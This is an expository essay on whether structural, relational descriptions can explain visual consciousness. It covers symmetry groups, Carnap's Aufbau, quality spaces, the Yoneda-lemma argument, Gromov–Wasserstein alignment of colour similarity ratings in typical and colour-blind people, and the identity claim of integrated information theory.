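# Can Structure Alone Explain Visual Consciousness and Intelligence?

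## What a structural description is and what it would have to explain

Visual consciousness is the experience of seeing. When a person looks at a tomato on a white plate, for example, the tomato looks red, round and to the left of a cup. This experience is a form of phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like for the person to have it. Neuroscientists can describe in some detail what happens in the person's eyes and brain, but they do not agree on why those events come with any experience at all, or why they come with this particular one.

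Some answers appeal to structure. Some proponents hold that the look of red is a place in a set of similarity relations with other colours. Others hold that the experience of space is a pattern of causes and effects among brain states, or that seeing depends on a symmetry of those states. In its strongest form, each proposal treats a visual experience as consisting entirely of relations. The obvious objection is that relations must hold between things, and that the redness is in those things. To judge this dispute, we need to know exactly what a structure is and what it is supposed to explain.

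### Structures and their symmetries

A structure is a set of elements and the relations among them. The elements can be anything. A relation can be a plain yes or no ("is next to") or carry a number ("is three metres from"). A structural description gives only the relations and leaves out what the elements are in themselves.

Suppose three posts, A, B and C, stand in a row a metre apart. Their structural description consists only of the distances between them: 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and 2 from A to C. It leaves out whether the posts are wood or iron. The same description would fit three musical tones if listeners judged the outer two to be twice as far apart as either is from the middle one.

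An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of two structures that preserves every relation. Matching A with the low tone, B with the middle one and C with the high one preserves every distance, so the posts and the tones have the same structure. But matching A with the high tone and C with the low one also preserves every distance, so the distances give no reason to choose one matching over the other.

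The reason is that the row of posts is symmetric. An automorphism is a rearrangement of a structure's elements that leaves all its relations unchanged. Leaving every element in place counts as one, called the identity. The row has exactly one other, which swaps A and C and keeps B in place. B has to stay because it is the only post at distance 1 from both of the others.

If C is moved further out, so that A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart, each point has its own pair of distances: 1 and 3 for A, 1 and 2 for B, and 2 and 3 for C. Any exchange of points now changes some distance, so only the identity preserves them all. Someone who knew only the distances could identify each point, whereas in the earlier row they could pick out B but couldn't tell A from C.

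A symmetry group is the set of all transformations that leave a given structure or property unchanged. It is a group in the mathematical sense because performing any two of these transformations in succession gives another in the set, and each can be undone by one in the set. If the transformations only rearrange a structure's own elements, the symmetry group is the set of its automorphisms. Three points separated by distances of 1, 1 and 2 have two automorphisms, three separated by distances of 1, 2 and 3 have one, and three with no relations among them have six. Adding relations can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Transformations may also act on more than the elements. Sliding a whole row of posts a metre to the east keeps every distance the same, so it also belongs to the symmetry group of the distances, even though no posts have traded places.

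In a passage from *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap imagined a map of the Eurasian railways that showed stations and lines but no names or true distances. A reader could try to recover the names by comparing the map with the actual network. They would look for the intersections where the most lines meet, count the stations from each to the next intersection along every line, and then examine how the neighbouring intersections connect. This would usually be enough to identify the stations. Two stations might still match after a survey of the whole network. Carnap concluded that if no relation known to any science distinguished them, they would be indistinguishable for science, and any remaining difference would be merely subjective. Critics of structural theories think that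 experience belongs to that remaining difference.

### Three meanings of a two-way relation

A "two-way relation" between internal states can mean any of three things, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

"Symmetric" can describe a relation that y bears to x whenever x bears it to y. Distance is symmetric, and similarity is too, at least on the usual models. The basic relation of Carnap's *Aufbau* involves similarity but is not symmetric. It holds between x and y when a person recollects x as similar to y, so x must come earlier.

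Symmetry can also mean a reciprocal causal connection, in which x affects y and y affects x. Two photographs of the same face resemble each other, although neither affects the other. Two nerve cells may excite each other, one strongly and the other weakly. Their connection is reciprocal, but "strongly excites" is not a symmetric relation because it holds in only one direction. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) applies integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with the causes and effects that a system's parts specify within the system. It proposes that grids with no built-in direction, which resemble the wiring of early visual cortex, underlie the feeling of extended space, and that directed grids underlie the feeling of time flowing.

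It can also mean a reversible transformation, one that another operation undoes. Shifting an image two pixels to the left is reversible, and it doesn't require any pixel to influence another. All automorphisms are reversible in this sense. Showing that two brain areas exchange signals in a causal loop therefore doesn't show that their states have a symmetry group of any interest, or vice versa.

### Character, presence and ability

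The character of an experience is what it is like to have it. Colour is the usual example, but Grasso and colleagues argue that spatial extension needs explaining just as much. They suggest that without it, colours would lie on top of one another, more as odours do, instead of feeling laid out in a field. Objects also contribute to the character of an experience, since unfamiliar ink marks look different from the same sort of marks seen as the letters of a word. Seeing as a whole also differs in character from hearing.

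In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) shows how much of this a structural description could at least record. He asks the reader to pretend that experience consists only of colours spread over a flat visual field. Two numbers, x and y, give a place in the field. Three more give a colour by its position on a red-green axis, a yellow-blue axis and a brightness axis. If every number lies in the interval from −1 to 1, called A, then a total visual experience is a function from A² to A³, which assigns one colour to each place. The experience of a blank wall is a constant function, and the experience of the tomato on its plate is a function that jumps at the tomato's edge.

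Carnap had already tried to define sight without mentioning anything visual, as the only sense with five dimensions. His construction failed on a technicality, because any finite set of the kind he used has dimension zero under the standard definition of dimension. Hannes Leitgeb later showed how to repair it with a different notion of dimension and a different starting point. Chalmers raises a harder difficulty, which this repair doesn't solve. The function from A² to A³ seems to leave open whether colours are involved at all, since some creature might have sounds spread over a two-dimensional field in exactly the same pattern. A thoroughgoing structuralist has to deny that this is possible and hold that seeing differs from hearing only in structure.

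The presence of experience is the fact that there is any experience at all, whatever it is like. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) says that it is logically consistent, on present understanding, to imagine a universe with the same material history in which our experiences were "different, or absent". This phrase covers both the character of experience ("different") and its presence ("absent"). Philosophers call a world where experience is absent but the material history is the same a zombie world. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) also uses this term for a world physically the same as ours but without consciousness.

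A theory might describe what red is like for any conscious creature without identifying which creatures are conscious. Most existing theories have the opposite gap. In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, the mathematician and philosopher Kleiner (2024) cites a list of at least 39 theories of consciousness and observes that the majority sort states or stimuli into conscious and unconscious ones. These theories explain little about what the conscious ones are like.

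Visual intelligence, by contrast, here means what a system is able to do by seeing, such as recognising a cup from a new angle or judging whether a gap is wide enough to walk through. Chalmers's 1995 list of the "easy problems" of consciousness, which the blog post *Chalmers’ theory of consciousness* (2019) reproduces, includes the ability to "discriminate, categorize, and react to environmental stimuli". These problems are comparatively easy because researchers know what kind of answer they need, a mechanism that performs the task. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* likewise distinguishes the evolution of a capacity to process information from the experience that accompanies it. So if some structure makes an animal or a robot see well, that tells us about its ability, but we would need a further argument to draw conclusions about character or presence.

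### A method and a thesis

Structuralism about experience is the thesis that an experience is fully determined by its relations. Kleiner complains that people often confuse this thesis with the method of describing experience with mathematical structures, and offers a test for the thesis. Structuralism about a domain is true if and only if the domain's only automorphism is the identity. If the distances between three experiences were 1, 2 and 3, the relations would distinguish each experience from the others. If the distances were 1, 1 and 2, two of the experiences could be swapped without changing any distance, so the relations would not settle which was which and structuralism about them would be false. Most of the spaces that scientists use fail the test. One can rotate a Euclidean plane, for instance, without changing any distance in it. The method does not require structuralism, because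 even a set of qualities with no relations among them counts as a mathematical structure. A researcher who thinks that colours have an ineffable inner nature can therefore use it without contradiction.

However, the test doesn't show whether a structure determines what its elements are. The distances between three tones could be 1, 2 and 3, just like those between three posts. Because this structure has no symmetries, each post has a unique place in its row, but nobody could tell from the distances whether they separate posts or tones.

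Chalmers adopts the method but rejects the thesis. Chalmers argues that a scientist who has lived entirely in a black-and-white room could learn much of the science of colour experience, because that part of it concerns how colours relate. In a note added in 2022, Chalmers uses the term "methodological structural realism" for the corresponding policy that the science of consciousness should concentrate on structural properties, even if other properties exist and we can know them. In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The epistemic version is that structure is all anyone can know about the character of experience, while the ontic version is that an experience is nothing over and above a structure.

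The choice of elements also matters. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) defend the slogan "all quality is structure" on behalf of integrated information theory. They mean intrinsic structure, which consists of the parts within a single experience and the ways those parts bind together. They contrast this with extrinsic approaches, which study how one experience relates to others. Kleiner's test suits extrinsic structure, where each experience is a point, but is too strict for intrinsic structure. A row of three points with distances 1, 1 and 2 differs as a whole from a row with distances 1, 2 and 3, even though the end points of the first row are interchangeable. A defender of intrinsic structure can therefore accept symmetries inside an experience and needs only that no two experiences of different character share the same internal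 structure.

### What it would take for structure to be enough

The strongest claim is that structure is logically sufficient for experience. If so, it would be a contradiction to describe the structure and deny the experience, as it is to describe a triangle with four sides. Many people report that they can conceive of the structure without the experience and find no contradiction. Defenders of the claim have to show that these people are confused. They also have to answer the argument from structure and dynamics, which is that structure and dynamics can only entail more structure and dynamics.

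Structure could instead be sufficient by a law of nature. *Structure & Quality* (Williams, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Williams adds a second rule that colours each cell redder the more crowded its surroundings are and bluer the emptier they are. This rule is a map φ: S → Q from structural states to qualities, and anyone who knows the pattern and the map can work out the colours. But the map is an addition to the game, which could run the same way with different colours or none, and the colours never affect what happens next. Williams does not believe that anyone can derive qualities from structure by first principles. A theory of consciousness with this form could predict every experience correctly, but it would give up the claim that experience is nothing over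 and above structure, because the law and the qualities would both be additions to structure.

Structure could also be sufficient in a way that makes the experience intelligible, so that we see why having this structure should feel like this. Hendren and colleagues contrast a "brute identity", the bare assertion that two things are the same, with an explanatory identity. They claim that their own theory offers the explanatory kind because it starts from properties of experience, translates them into causal terms, and then accounts for space, time and objects with a single set of principles. How satisfying people find this depends partly on psychology. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, points out that consciousness might still seem mysterious even after scientists have a theory of it. If so, a lingering sense of mystery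 does not refute a structural theory, and for the same reason a feeling of insight should not count as much support for one. Intelligibility is also not simply a higher grade of sufficiency than the other two, since a theorem can hold by logic even if its proof is too long for anyone to understand.

All of these are claims that structure is enough. A much weaker claim is that structure is necessary, meaning that no experience of a given character occurs without the right structure, though something more may be required. If two people experience colours alike, their judgements of which colours resemble which should match. A mismatch would therefore count against their experiences being the same, but a match would not prove that they are. Hendren and colleagues likewise treat a relational match as a necessary condition for two experiences being the same, not as direct evidence that they are.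 Few dispute that experiences have some structure, and Kleiner infers that any research programme that targets experience in full must include structural work. The main disagreement is over sufficiency, and the answer may differ for character, presence and visual ability. One could consistently hold that structure settles character by a law of nature, does not account for presence, and makes visual ability fully intelligible.

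### From Russell to the structural turn

The modern notion of structure owes much to Bertrand Russell. In the chapter "Similarity of Relations" of his *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, he defined a "likeness" between relations and illustrated it with a map, whose spatial relations are like those of the country it depicts. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he argued that physics reveals the relations among things but not their intrinsic quality. The mathematician Max Newman soon objected that any collection of the right size has any structure one likes, unless one restricts which relations count. Later philosophers concluded from Russell's argument that consciousness may be the intrinsic quality that physics leaves out.

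Carnap hoped to make science objective by turning every scientific statement into a statement about structure, because two people cannot compare their sensations directly but can compare the relations among them. The main system of the *Aufbau* starts from whole momentary experiences, not yet divided into sight, hearing and the other senses, and from a single relation, recollected similarity. Near the end of the book, Carnap tried to replace even that relation with pure logic. To do so, he had to add a basic term for relations that are "natural" and open to experience. That term is not a logical one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so perhaps the most determined attempt at a purely structural description of experience still relied on one non-structural term.

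Moritz Schlick, Carnap's colleague in Vienna, observed that people can communicate the form of their experience even if they cannot communicate its content. Kleiner (2019) builds on this observation in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*. In the early 1990s, the philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal developed ways to construct quality spaces, in which each quality is a point and the distance between two points represents how different the qualities feel. By Kleiner's account, a 2008 version of integrated information theory was the first formalised theory of consciousness to use mathematical spaces. *Consciousness and the structuring property of typical data* (2012) proposed that a brain state means almost nothing on its own and becomes rich in relations only against the background of the brain's typical states, so experience might largely be a mathematical structure.

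By 2024 Kleiner saw early signs of a "structural turn" in virtually every field that studies consciousness, but counted only two theories that define a space of experiences: integrated information theory and Jonathan Mason's expected float entropy minimisation. Structural work has since spread to artificial systems. *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026) derives its structures from relations between actual and possible experiences, without giving special standing to either brains or AI.

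## Experience defined by similarity to other experiences

It is hard to say what orange looks like without mentioning other colours, and Austen Clark built a theory on this difficulty. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, quotes Clark's attempt to define orange as a reddish yellow that resembles red as much as yellow, is complementary to turquoise, and is more like red or yellow than like turquoise. Clark thought every other colour word would be defined the same way, and concluded that the qualities of experience seem intrinsic but are really relational. On this view, the redness a person experiences when looking at a tomato is only the way that experience relates to all the others they could have.

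### Quality spaces

Lyre explains how to construct the quality spaces of Clark and Rosenthal using psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. The unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. For weights it is about 2 per cent, so someone holding 50 grams notices a change only when the weight reaches 51, and someone holding 100 grams only when it reaches 102. Researchers then ask people to rate how similar stimuli are, and use the ratings to order the experiences.

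Similarity ratings arrange colours in a circle. The wavelengths of visible light form a line from violet to red, but people judge violet and red to be alike, so the ends join up, with the purples in between. No single wavelength of light looks purple. Adding a second dimension for saturation turns the circle into a disc, and a third for lightness turns the disc into a solid. The solid of all the colours people can experience has a complicated, lopsided shape.

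Lyre argues that if colour experiences were intrinsic, and therefore unrelated, nobody could explain why orange resembles red. But intrinsic properties can be related. A stone's mass is a standard example of an intrinsic property, and one stone is heavier than another because of the mass each has. Orange might likewise resemble red because of what each is like in itself.

Lyre has better evidence from the senses. The same lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that was just cooled and cool to one that was just warmed. Some cells in the retina detect that one side of an edge is lighter than the other without recording how light either side is. So sensory systems work largely with differences. Lyre argues that this makes the relational view more plausible but doesn't claim it as proof, and it doesn't follow that the feeling of warmth consists of differences.

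### Lyre's two assumptions

Lyre's own theory, neurophenomenal structuralism, rests on two assumptions:

1. Its place in the structure of a quality space fully individuates an experience, meaning that this place settles which experience it is.
2. The structure of neural states mirrors the structure of the quality space.

Lyre defines "mirrors" as a surjective homomorphism from neural states to experiences. It assigns an experience to each neural state so that related neural states have correspondingly related experiences, and every experience corresponds to at least one neural state. Unlike an isomorphism, it can assign the same experience to several neural states, so two brains could differ in many details while their owners had the same experiences. The second assumption doesn't depend on the first, so a researcher who believes in an intrinsic redness can still use neural structure as a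 guide to the structure of experience.

The first assumption fails for elements that a symmetry can exchange, like the end posts of an evenly spaced row. Lyre calls elements "maximally structurally individuated" when every element has a unique place, but adds that the structure still gives them no intrinsic properties. This is not a problem for Lyre, who thinks that colour experiences have no intrinsic qualities to capture.

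Lyre does insist that we know what the relations are, since otherwise Newman's objection applies. An ordering of unspecified objects might mean that one is greater than the next, or older, or more jealous. Lyre argues that relations of space and time pass into the nervous system unchanged in kind. Two successive touches on the arm excite two separate nerve fibres in turn, so their separation and order are preserved even though the mechanical force is not. Colour is then grounded through links between the senses, as when a person sees a black surface in the sun and also feels that it is hot. This may explain how brain states come to be about the world, but it is less clear that it helps with the quality space. The basic relation there is felt dissimilarity, which is neither spatial nor temporal and is hard to define without mentioning how things feel.

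The theory concerns only what an experience is like. According to Lyre, to see red is to occupy a particular location among all possible colour experiences and also to be the target of some general mechanism that makes states conscious. Other theories have to explain that mechanism.

### The Yoneda argument

In *A relational approach to consciousness*, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2022) defend relational descriptions with a theorem from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them. The paper is part of a programme called Qualia Structure ("qualia" are the qualities of experience). According to KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, Tsuchiya's group set out to develop a mathematical foundation for characterising qualia and an experimental method in which people report on very large numbers of similarities.

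A category consists of objects and arrows. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C, and in a longer chain, which neighbouring pair is combined first doesn't affect the result. Each object also has an identity arrow to itself, which changes nothing when combined with another arrow. Two objects are isomorphic if an arrow runs from one to the other and a second arrow undoes it. Tsuchiya and Saigo give a toy example in which the objects are the experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine. An arrow connects two of them if their colours are nearly indistinguishable.

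The theorem, called the Yoneda lemma, concerns the complete list of an object's arrows. Let Hom(A, X) be the set of arrows from A to X, and let Hom(A, −) be the assignment of this set to every object X in the category. Hom(A, −) is a functor, which here means that it assigns a set to each object and a function to each arrow in a way that respects how arrows combine. Let F be any other functor of this kind. A natural transformation from Hom(A, −) to F is a translation of the first functor's sets into the second's that agrees with all the arrows, and Nat stands for the set of such translations. The lemma is:

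Nat(Hom(A, −), F) ≅ F(A)

The ways of translating A's complete list of arrows into F correspond one to one with the elements of the set F(A). This is because any arrow f from A to X is the same as A's identity arrow followed by f. Since a translation must agree with the arrows, the value in F(A) that it gives the identity arrow determines all its other values.

Now let F be Hom(B, −), the list of B's arrows. The translations from A's list into B's then correspond to the elements of Hom(B, A), which are the arrows from B to A. Reversible translations correspond to reversible arrows, so:

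A ≅ B if and only if Hom(A, −) ≅ Hom(B, −)

Two objects are isomorphic exactly when their relations to every object in the category match. Tsuchiya and Saigo infer that scientists could characterise an experience through its relations even if they can't describe it directly.

The sunset example has a flaw, because near-indistinguishability does not always carry over from one pair to the next. By the 2 per cent rule, a person can't tell 50 grams from 50.5, or 50.5 from 51, but can tell 50 from 51. Two arrows would then fail to combine, so there would be no category. Tsuchiya and Saigo suggest using "enriched" categories, which allow degrees of similarity and for which a version of the lemma still holds. If the degrees are distances, the proof is short. Suppose every point in the space is as far from A as it is from B. A is one of those points, and its distance from itself is 0, so its distance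 from B is also 0. The proof works only because the complete list of distances already includes the one between A and B.

The same thing happens when Tsuchiya and Saigo apply the lemma to a well-known illusion. Two squares on a drawing of a chequerboard reflect the same amount of light, but the one in a shadow looks bright and the other looks dark. They relate differently to the squares around them, so they aren't isomorphic as experiences. The lemma implies that they should look the same once their relations no longer differ. When the surrounding squares were painted white, the two looked the same to Saigo, while Tsuchiya found them much more alike but could still tell them apart. However, "looks the same as" is one of these relations, so the implication could hardly have turned out false. Tsuchiya and Saigo acknowledge that the lemma yields no surprises in categories as simple as this one.

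The lemma also has limits as support for structuralism. It determines an object only up to isomorphism, and which objects are isomorphic depends on the arrows. In the category of sets and functions, {a, b, c, d, e} is isomorphic to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, even though one contains letters and the other numbers. In the toy category of reds, all three experiences are isomorphic even if their shades differ slightly.

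The lemma also applies only to objects in the same category, which someone has to choose first. It could in principle apply to one person's red at the centre and at the edge of the visual field, since that person can compare them. Nobody can compare one person's red with another's, so no experiment supplies the arrows between them. Tsuchiya and Saigo therefore compare people by looking for functors from one person's category to the other's. The existence of a functor is a weak condition. In their example, Ms X finds three reds nearly indistinguishable and Mr Y tells them all apart. There are 27 functors from Mr Y's category to Ms X's, because each of his three objects can go to any of her three. There are three in the other direction, each of which sends all her reds to one of his.

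Finally, the lemma holds in every category, including one whose arrows mean "has the same intrinsic quality as", so someone who believes in intrinsic redness can accept it without changing their mind. The lemma does justify identifying an object by its relations, because a complete account of those relations within a given category is enough to identify the object up to isomorphism.

Tsuchiya and Saigo quote a critic who imagines an unfamiliar creature called Karl. Karl looks at three shapes and has three experiences, the first more like the second than like the third. We can't tell from this whether the experiences are of reds or greens, or even of colours or smells. Tsuchiya and Saigo reply that their proposal relies on the whole collection of relations, which is much richer than three comparisons. They add that no clinical report describes a patient who lost red but kept the other colours.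 The first point is fair, since more relations rule out more alternatives. The clinical evidence is weaker, because it suggests that colour experiences depend on shared mechanisms in the brain, which could be true whether or not each experience also has an intrinsic quality.

Hendren and colleagues interpret the programme in two ways. In the more ambitious interpretation, relations between experiences are more fundamental than the experiences themselves. In the other, the programme supplies data that any theory of consciousness must fit, and the experiments require only this interpretation. They see a practical advantage in collecting such data, because people find it easier to compare two experiences than to describe one.

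### Matching colours without their names

Researchers usually compare two people's similarity ratings by correlating them pair by pair. If both people rate red and orange as close and red and blue as far apart, the correlation is high. This procedure assumes that a red patch gives both people corresponding experiences, which is what the comparison is meant to test. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, avoided this assumption by using unsupervised alignment, which ignores the colour labels and looks for the best match between two sets of ratings using only the distances within each set.

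To measure how well two structures fit, they used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Let D_ik be the distance between colours i and k for one person, and D′_jl the distance between colours j and l for another. A transport plan Γ states what share of each colour in the first structure goes to each colour in the second, with Γ_ij as the share that goes from i to j. The cost of a plan is

Σ (D_ik − D′_jl)² Γ_ij Γ_kl

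summed over all i, j, k and l. The lowest possible cost measures how far apart the structures are (some definitions take its square root), and the plan that achieves it is the best match.

An example with three colours can be worked out by hand. Suppose Ana's distances are 2 between red and orange, 4 between red and blue, and 5 between orange and blue. Ben has rated the same colours, but we know them only as X, Y and Z. His distances are 4 between X and Y, 6 between X and Z, and 2 between Y and Z. There are six ways to match the colours one to one. In each, Γ is 1/3 for every matched pair and 0 elsewhere, and the formula counts each distance twice, so the cost is 2/9 of the sum of the squared differences between Ana's distances and Ben's matching ones.

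| Ben's partners for Ana's red, orange, blue | Squared errors (red–orange, red–blue, orange–blue) | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, Z, X | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Z, Y, X | 0, 4, 1 | 5 | 1.11 |
| Y, X, Z | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | 2.00 |
| X, Y, Z | 4, 4, 9 | 17 | 3.78 |
| Z, X, Y | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | 4.67 |
| X, Z, Y | 16, 0, 9 | 25 | 5.56 |

The first matching fits best, and dividing a colour between several partners would not improve the fit here. We check the labels only after choosing the matching. If Y was red, Z orange and X blue, we have identified all three colours without using their names.

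Suppose that Carla's distances are 2 between red and orange, 5 between red and blue, and 4 between orange and blue. Her distances correlate with Ana's at about 0.79 when the colors are paired by label. But the alignment matches Ana's red with Carla's orange and Ana's orange with Carla's red, giving a Gromov–Wasserstein distance of exactly zero. The two structures are isomorphic, but only blue is matched with its own label. So neither a high correlation nor a Gromov–Wasserstein distance of zero guarantees that the alignment will match colors by label.

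### Typical and atypical colour vision

Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which can be matched one-to-one in more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways, too many to check individually. Instead, they ran a numerical search 200 times from different starting points and settings, and kept the solution with the lowest Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

The online participants were 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, most of whom probably had some form of red-green deficiency. The researchers checked the reports of colour blindness with a modified Ishihara test, in which people try to read figures made of coloured dots. There were 4,371 pairs of colours to rate, including each colour paired with itself, but nobody rated more than 162, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 randomly chosen people at a time. They estimated the position of each colour that best explained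 the pooled ratings, then calculated the distances between those positions. For each kind of comparison, they drew 20 pairs of groups, with no person in both groups of a pair.

The table shows the average share of colours whose correct partner was the most probable match, or among the three or five most probable. The chance rates are what random matching would produce.

| Groups compared | Most probable | Top three | Top five |
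|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The comparisons within each population served as a positive control, since the method should succeed there if it works at all. It failed across populations even though their ratings were clearly related. In the pair of groups that Kawakita and colleagues present in detail, the distances correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups and 0.91 for two atypical ones. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* contains a similar result, with a correlation of 0.57 between typical and atypical participants but a match for only 7.53 per cent of colours. Kawakita and colleagues think the cause is probably a local difference, because reds and greens lie close together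 in the atypical structure while the overall arrangement stays much the same. In their simulations, every pair of structures correlated at about 0.7, but the matching rate ranged from chance to nearly perfect.

Colour scientists have long arranged colours systematically, as IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* notes, citing the Munsell system. The alignment adds a test of whether relations alone can identify each colour. If the colour solid had a strong symmetry, such as a rotation that left all the distances nearly unchanged, the method would often settle on a rotated match. Its success suggests that human colour structure is asymmetric enough to give most colours a recognisable place. Lyre's first assumption requires at least this much, because if two colours had interchangeable places, their places could not explain the difference between them.

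Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that if two people's structures don't map onto each other exactly, their experiences must differ. But in their own data, the most probable match between two random samples of people with typical vision was wrong for about half the colours. These two groups presumably see colours in much the same ways, so noise in the ratings must account for much of the mismatch. A failed match between populations is therefore evidence of different experiences only when it is much worse than the matches within each population, as it was in their study.

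Pooling can also hide individual differences. If a few people in every group had an unusual colour structure, the averages might still align, so the study can't show whether two particular people see red alike. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, and they plan to collect them.

### Children and adults

If the structure of colour experience came from learning colour words, it should be different in young children. Yusuke Moriguchi's team tested this with a task that needs very little language. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults rated the similarity of nine colours on a four-point scale. The structure was much the same at all ages, in both countries, and whether people took part online or in person, though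 ratings for a few pairs of colours changed slightly with age.

To check that the children's answers were meaningful, the team showed them pairs a second time and correlated the two sets of ratings. Watanabe and Moriguchi (2026), in *The double-pass correlation*, report that the team excluded 31 of the 73 children aged 3 and 4, including 14 whose correlation fell below 0.30 and 13 who didn't finish, and 18 of the 162 children aged 5 and 6. In a laboratory version with 81 trials and 81 repeats, the average correlation was 0.70 for the 30 children aged 3 to 6 who remained and 0.87 for 31 adults. A child who consistently saw colours in an unusual arrangement would pass this check, so the selection doesn't make the main result circular. But the result provides little evidence about the youngest children who couldn't do the task.

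Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that the small changes with age are an artefact. They simulated children by adding noise to real adults' ratings, including random answers on 20 per cent of trials for 3-year-olds and 5 per cent for 12-year-olds. The simulation reproduced the apparent changes. Adults rate red and blue near the bottom of the similarity scale, so random errors mostly raise the average. If anything, this criticism supports the main finding, since children who differ from adults only in noise have the same underlying structure.

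Bosten and Franklin also raise an objection that applies to the adult study. Models of basic colour signals early in the visual system can account well for the geometry of similarity ratings. A change at any level, from the cones of the eye to the cortex, could alter the ratings, so the task can't isolate processes specific to experience. Kawakita and colleagues accept that the ratings may also partly reflect what people know about colours.

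### Why a match is not proof

Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as only a necessary condition for shared experience. An earlier abstract by Kawakita et al. made the stronger claim that one typical person's red "is indeed" another's "from a structural perspective". The 2025 paper uses "relationally equivalent" instead.

Inferring shared experience from matching similarity ratings requires Lyre's first assumption, that a place in the structure settles which experience a person has. If that is true, people with the same complete structure have the same experiences. If it is false, two people's ratings could match perfectly even though their experiences differed, as in the old thought experiment about inverted colours. Collecting more ratings can't show whether the assumption is true, because the ratings would be the same either way. In an example from Kawakita and colleagues, large language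 models can generate colour similarities that align with those of people with typical vision, but the researchers don't conclude that the models experience colour.

A structuralist can reply that similarities among 93 colours are a small part of the structure that matters. Kawakita and colleagues want to add comparisons between the senses. A musical note might resemble a particular colour, but it would generally resemble other notes more, so nobody would confuse the two in a large enough structure. This would deal with some of the cases that troubled Karl's critic, because a pattern shared by a few colours and a few smells might disappear once each had to fit with everything else. It would not show that a sound is nothing more than its place in the larger structure, since someone who believes sounds also have an intrinsic quality would expect the same ratings.

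## Experience as a structure of causes and effects within the brain

Similarity ratings compare one experience with another, so they reveal little about how the parts of a single experience fit together. A person looking at a tomato on a plate sees, at once, a red region inside a white one and a cup to one side. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and many colleagues, holds that this arrangement is the experience itself and is identical to a pattern of causes and effects among parts of the brain. The theory is the most developed version of the claim that structure is sufficient for experience.

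### The identity claim

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with five properties they think every conceivable experience must have, and illustrate them with someone waking up in a bedroom. The experience exists for the person having it. It is this specific experience and no other. It is a single whole, so the left side of the room isn't experienced separately from the right. It has a definite extent, including the scene ahead but not the wall behind the person's head. It has parts that are related to each other, such as the body on the bed and the bed in the room.

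They then turn each property into a requirement on a physical system. The system must have causes and effects within itself, and these must be specific. It must have them as a whole, so that any division into parts would disrupt them, and it must consist of a definite set of units. Finally, its subsets must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap. "Physical" here means only able to be affected and to affect something else. A complete description of a system is a table that gives, for every state in which someone could set the units, the probability of each possible next state. Albantakis and colleagues expect that such tables would eventually leave "neither room nor need to assume intrinsic properties or laws".

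The identity claim is that an experience is the structure of causes and effects that one can work out from this table, "with no additional ingredients". On this view, the amount of structure corresponds to how much consciousness there is, and its form corresponds to what the experience is like, so a single description of the structure would be enough to determine both.

According to Albantakis and colleagues, the five requirements are necessary because no experience could lack the matching properties, and sufficient because experience has no other essential property that would need a sixth. The argument for sufficiency is weaker, because it assumes that each physical requirement captures the property it stands for. For example, the theory translates "existing for itself" into "having causes and effects within itself". A heating system with a thermostat arguably has such causes and effects,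 but a sceptic would dispute that anything exists for the heating system. Albantakis and colleagues call the translation an "inference to a good explanation", so its support has to come from how much the theory explains.

### From two units to Φ

Suppose a system has two units, A and B, each of which can be on or off. At every time step, each unit copies the other's previous state. A is now on and B is off.

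The calculation starts with the system as a whole. Its next state must be A off and B on, and its previous state must have been the same. To measure how much the current state s constrains a possible next state s̄, the theory uses

ii = p(s̄ | s) × log₂ [ p(s̄ | s) / p(s̄) ]

Here p(s̄ | s) is the probability of s̄ given the current state s, and p(s̄) is its average probability over all the states the system could have been set to. The logarithm measures how far p(s̄ | s) departs from chance, p(s̄), and the factor in front of it lowers the score when the probability is spread over several outcomes. For the copying pair, the next state is certain and its probability by chance is 1/4, so ii = 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. A similar formula for the cause also gives 2.

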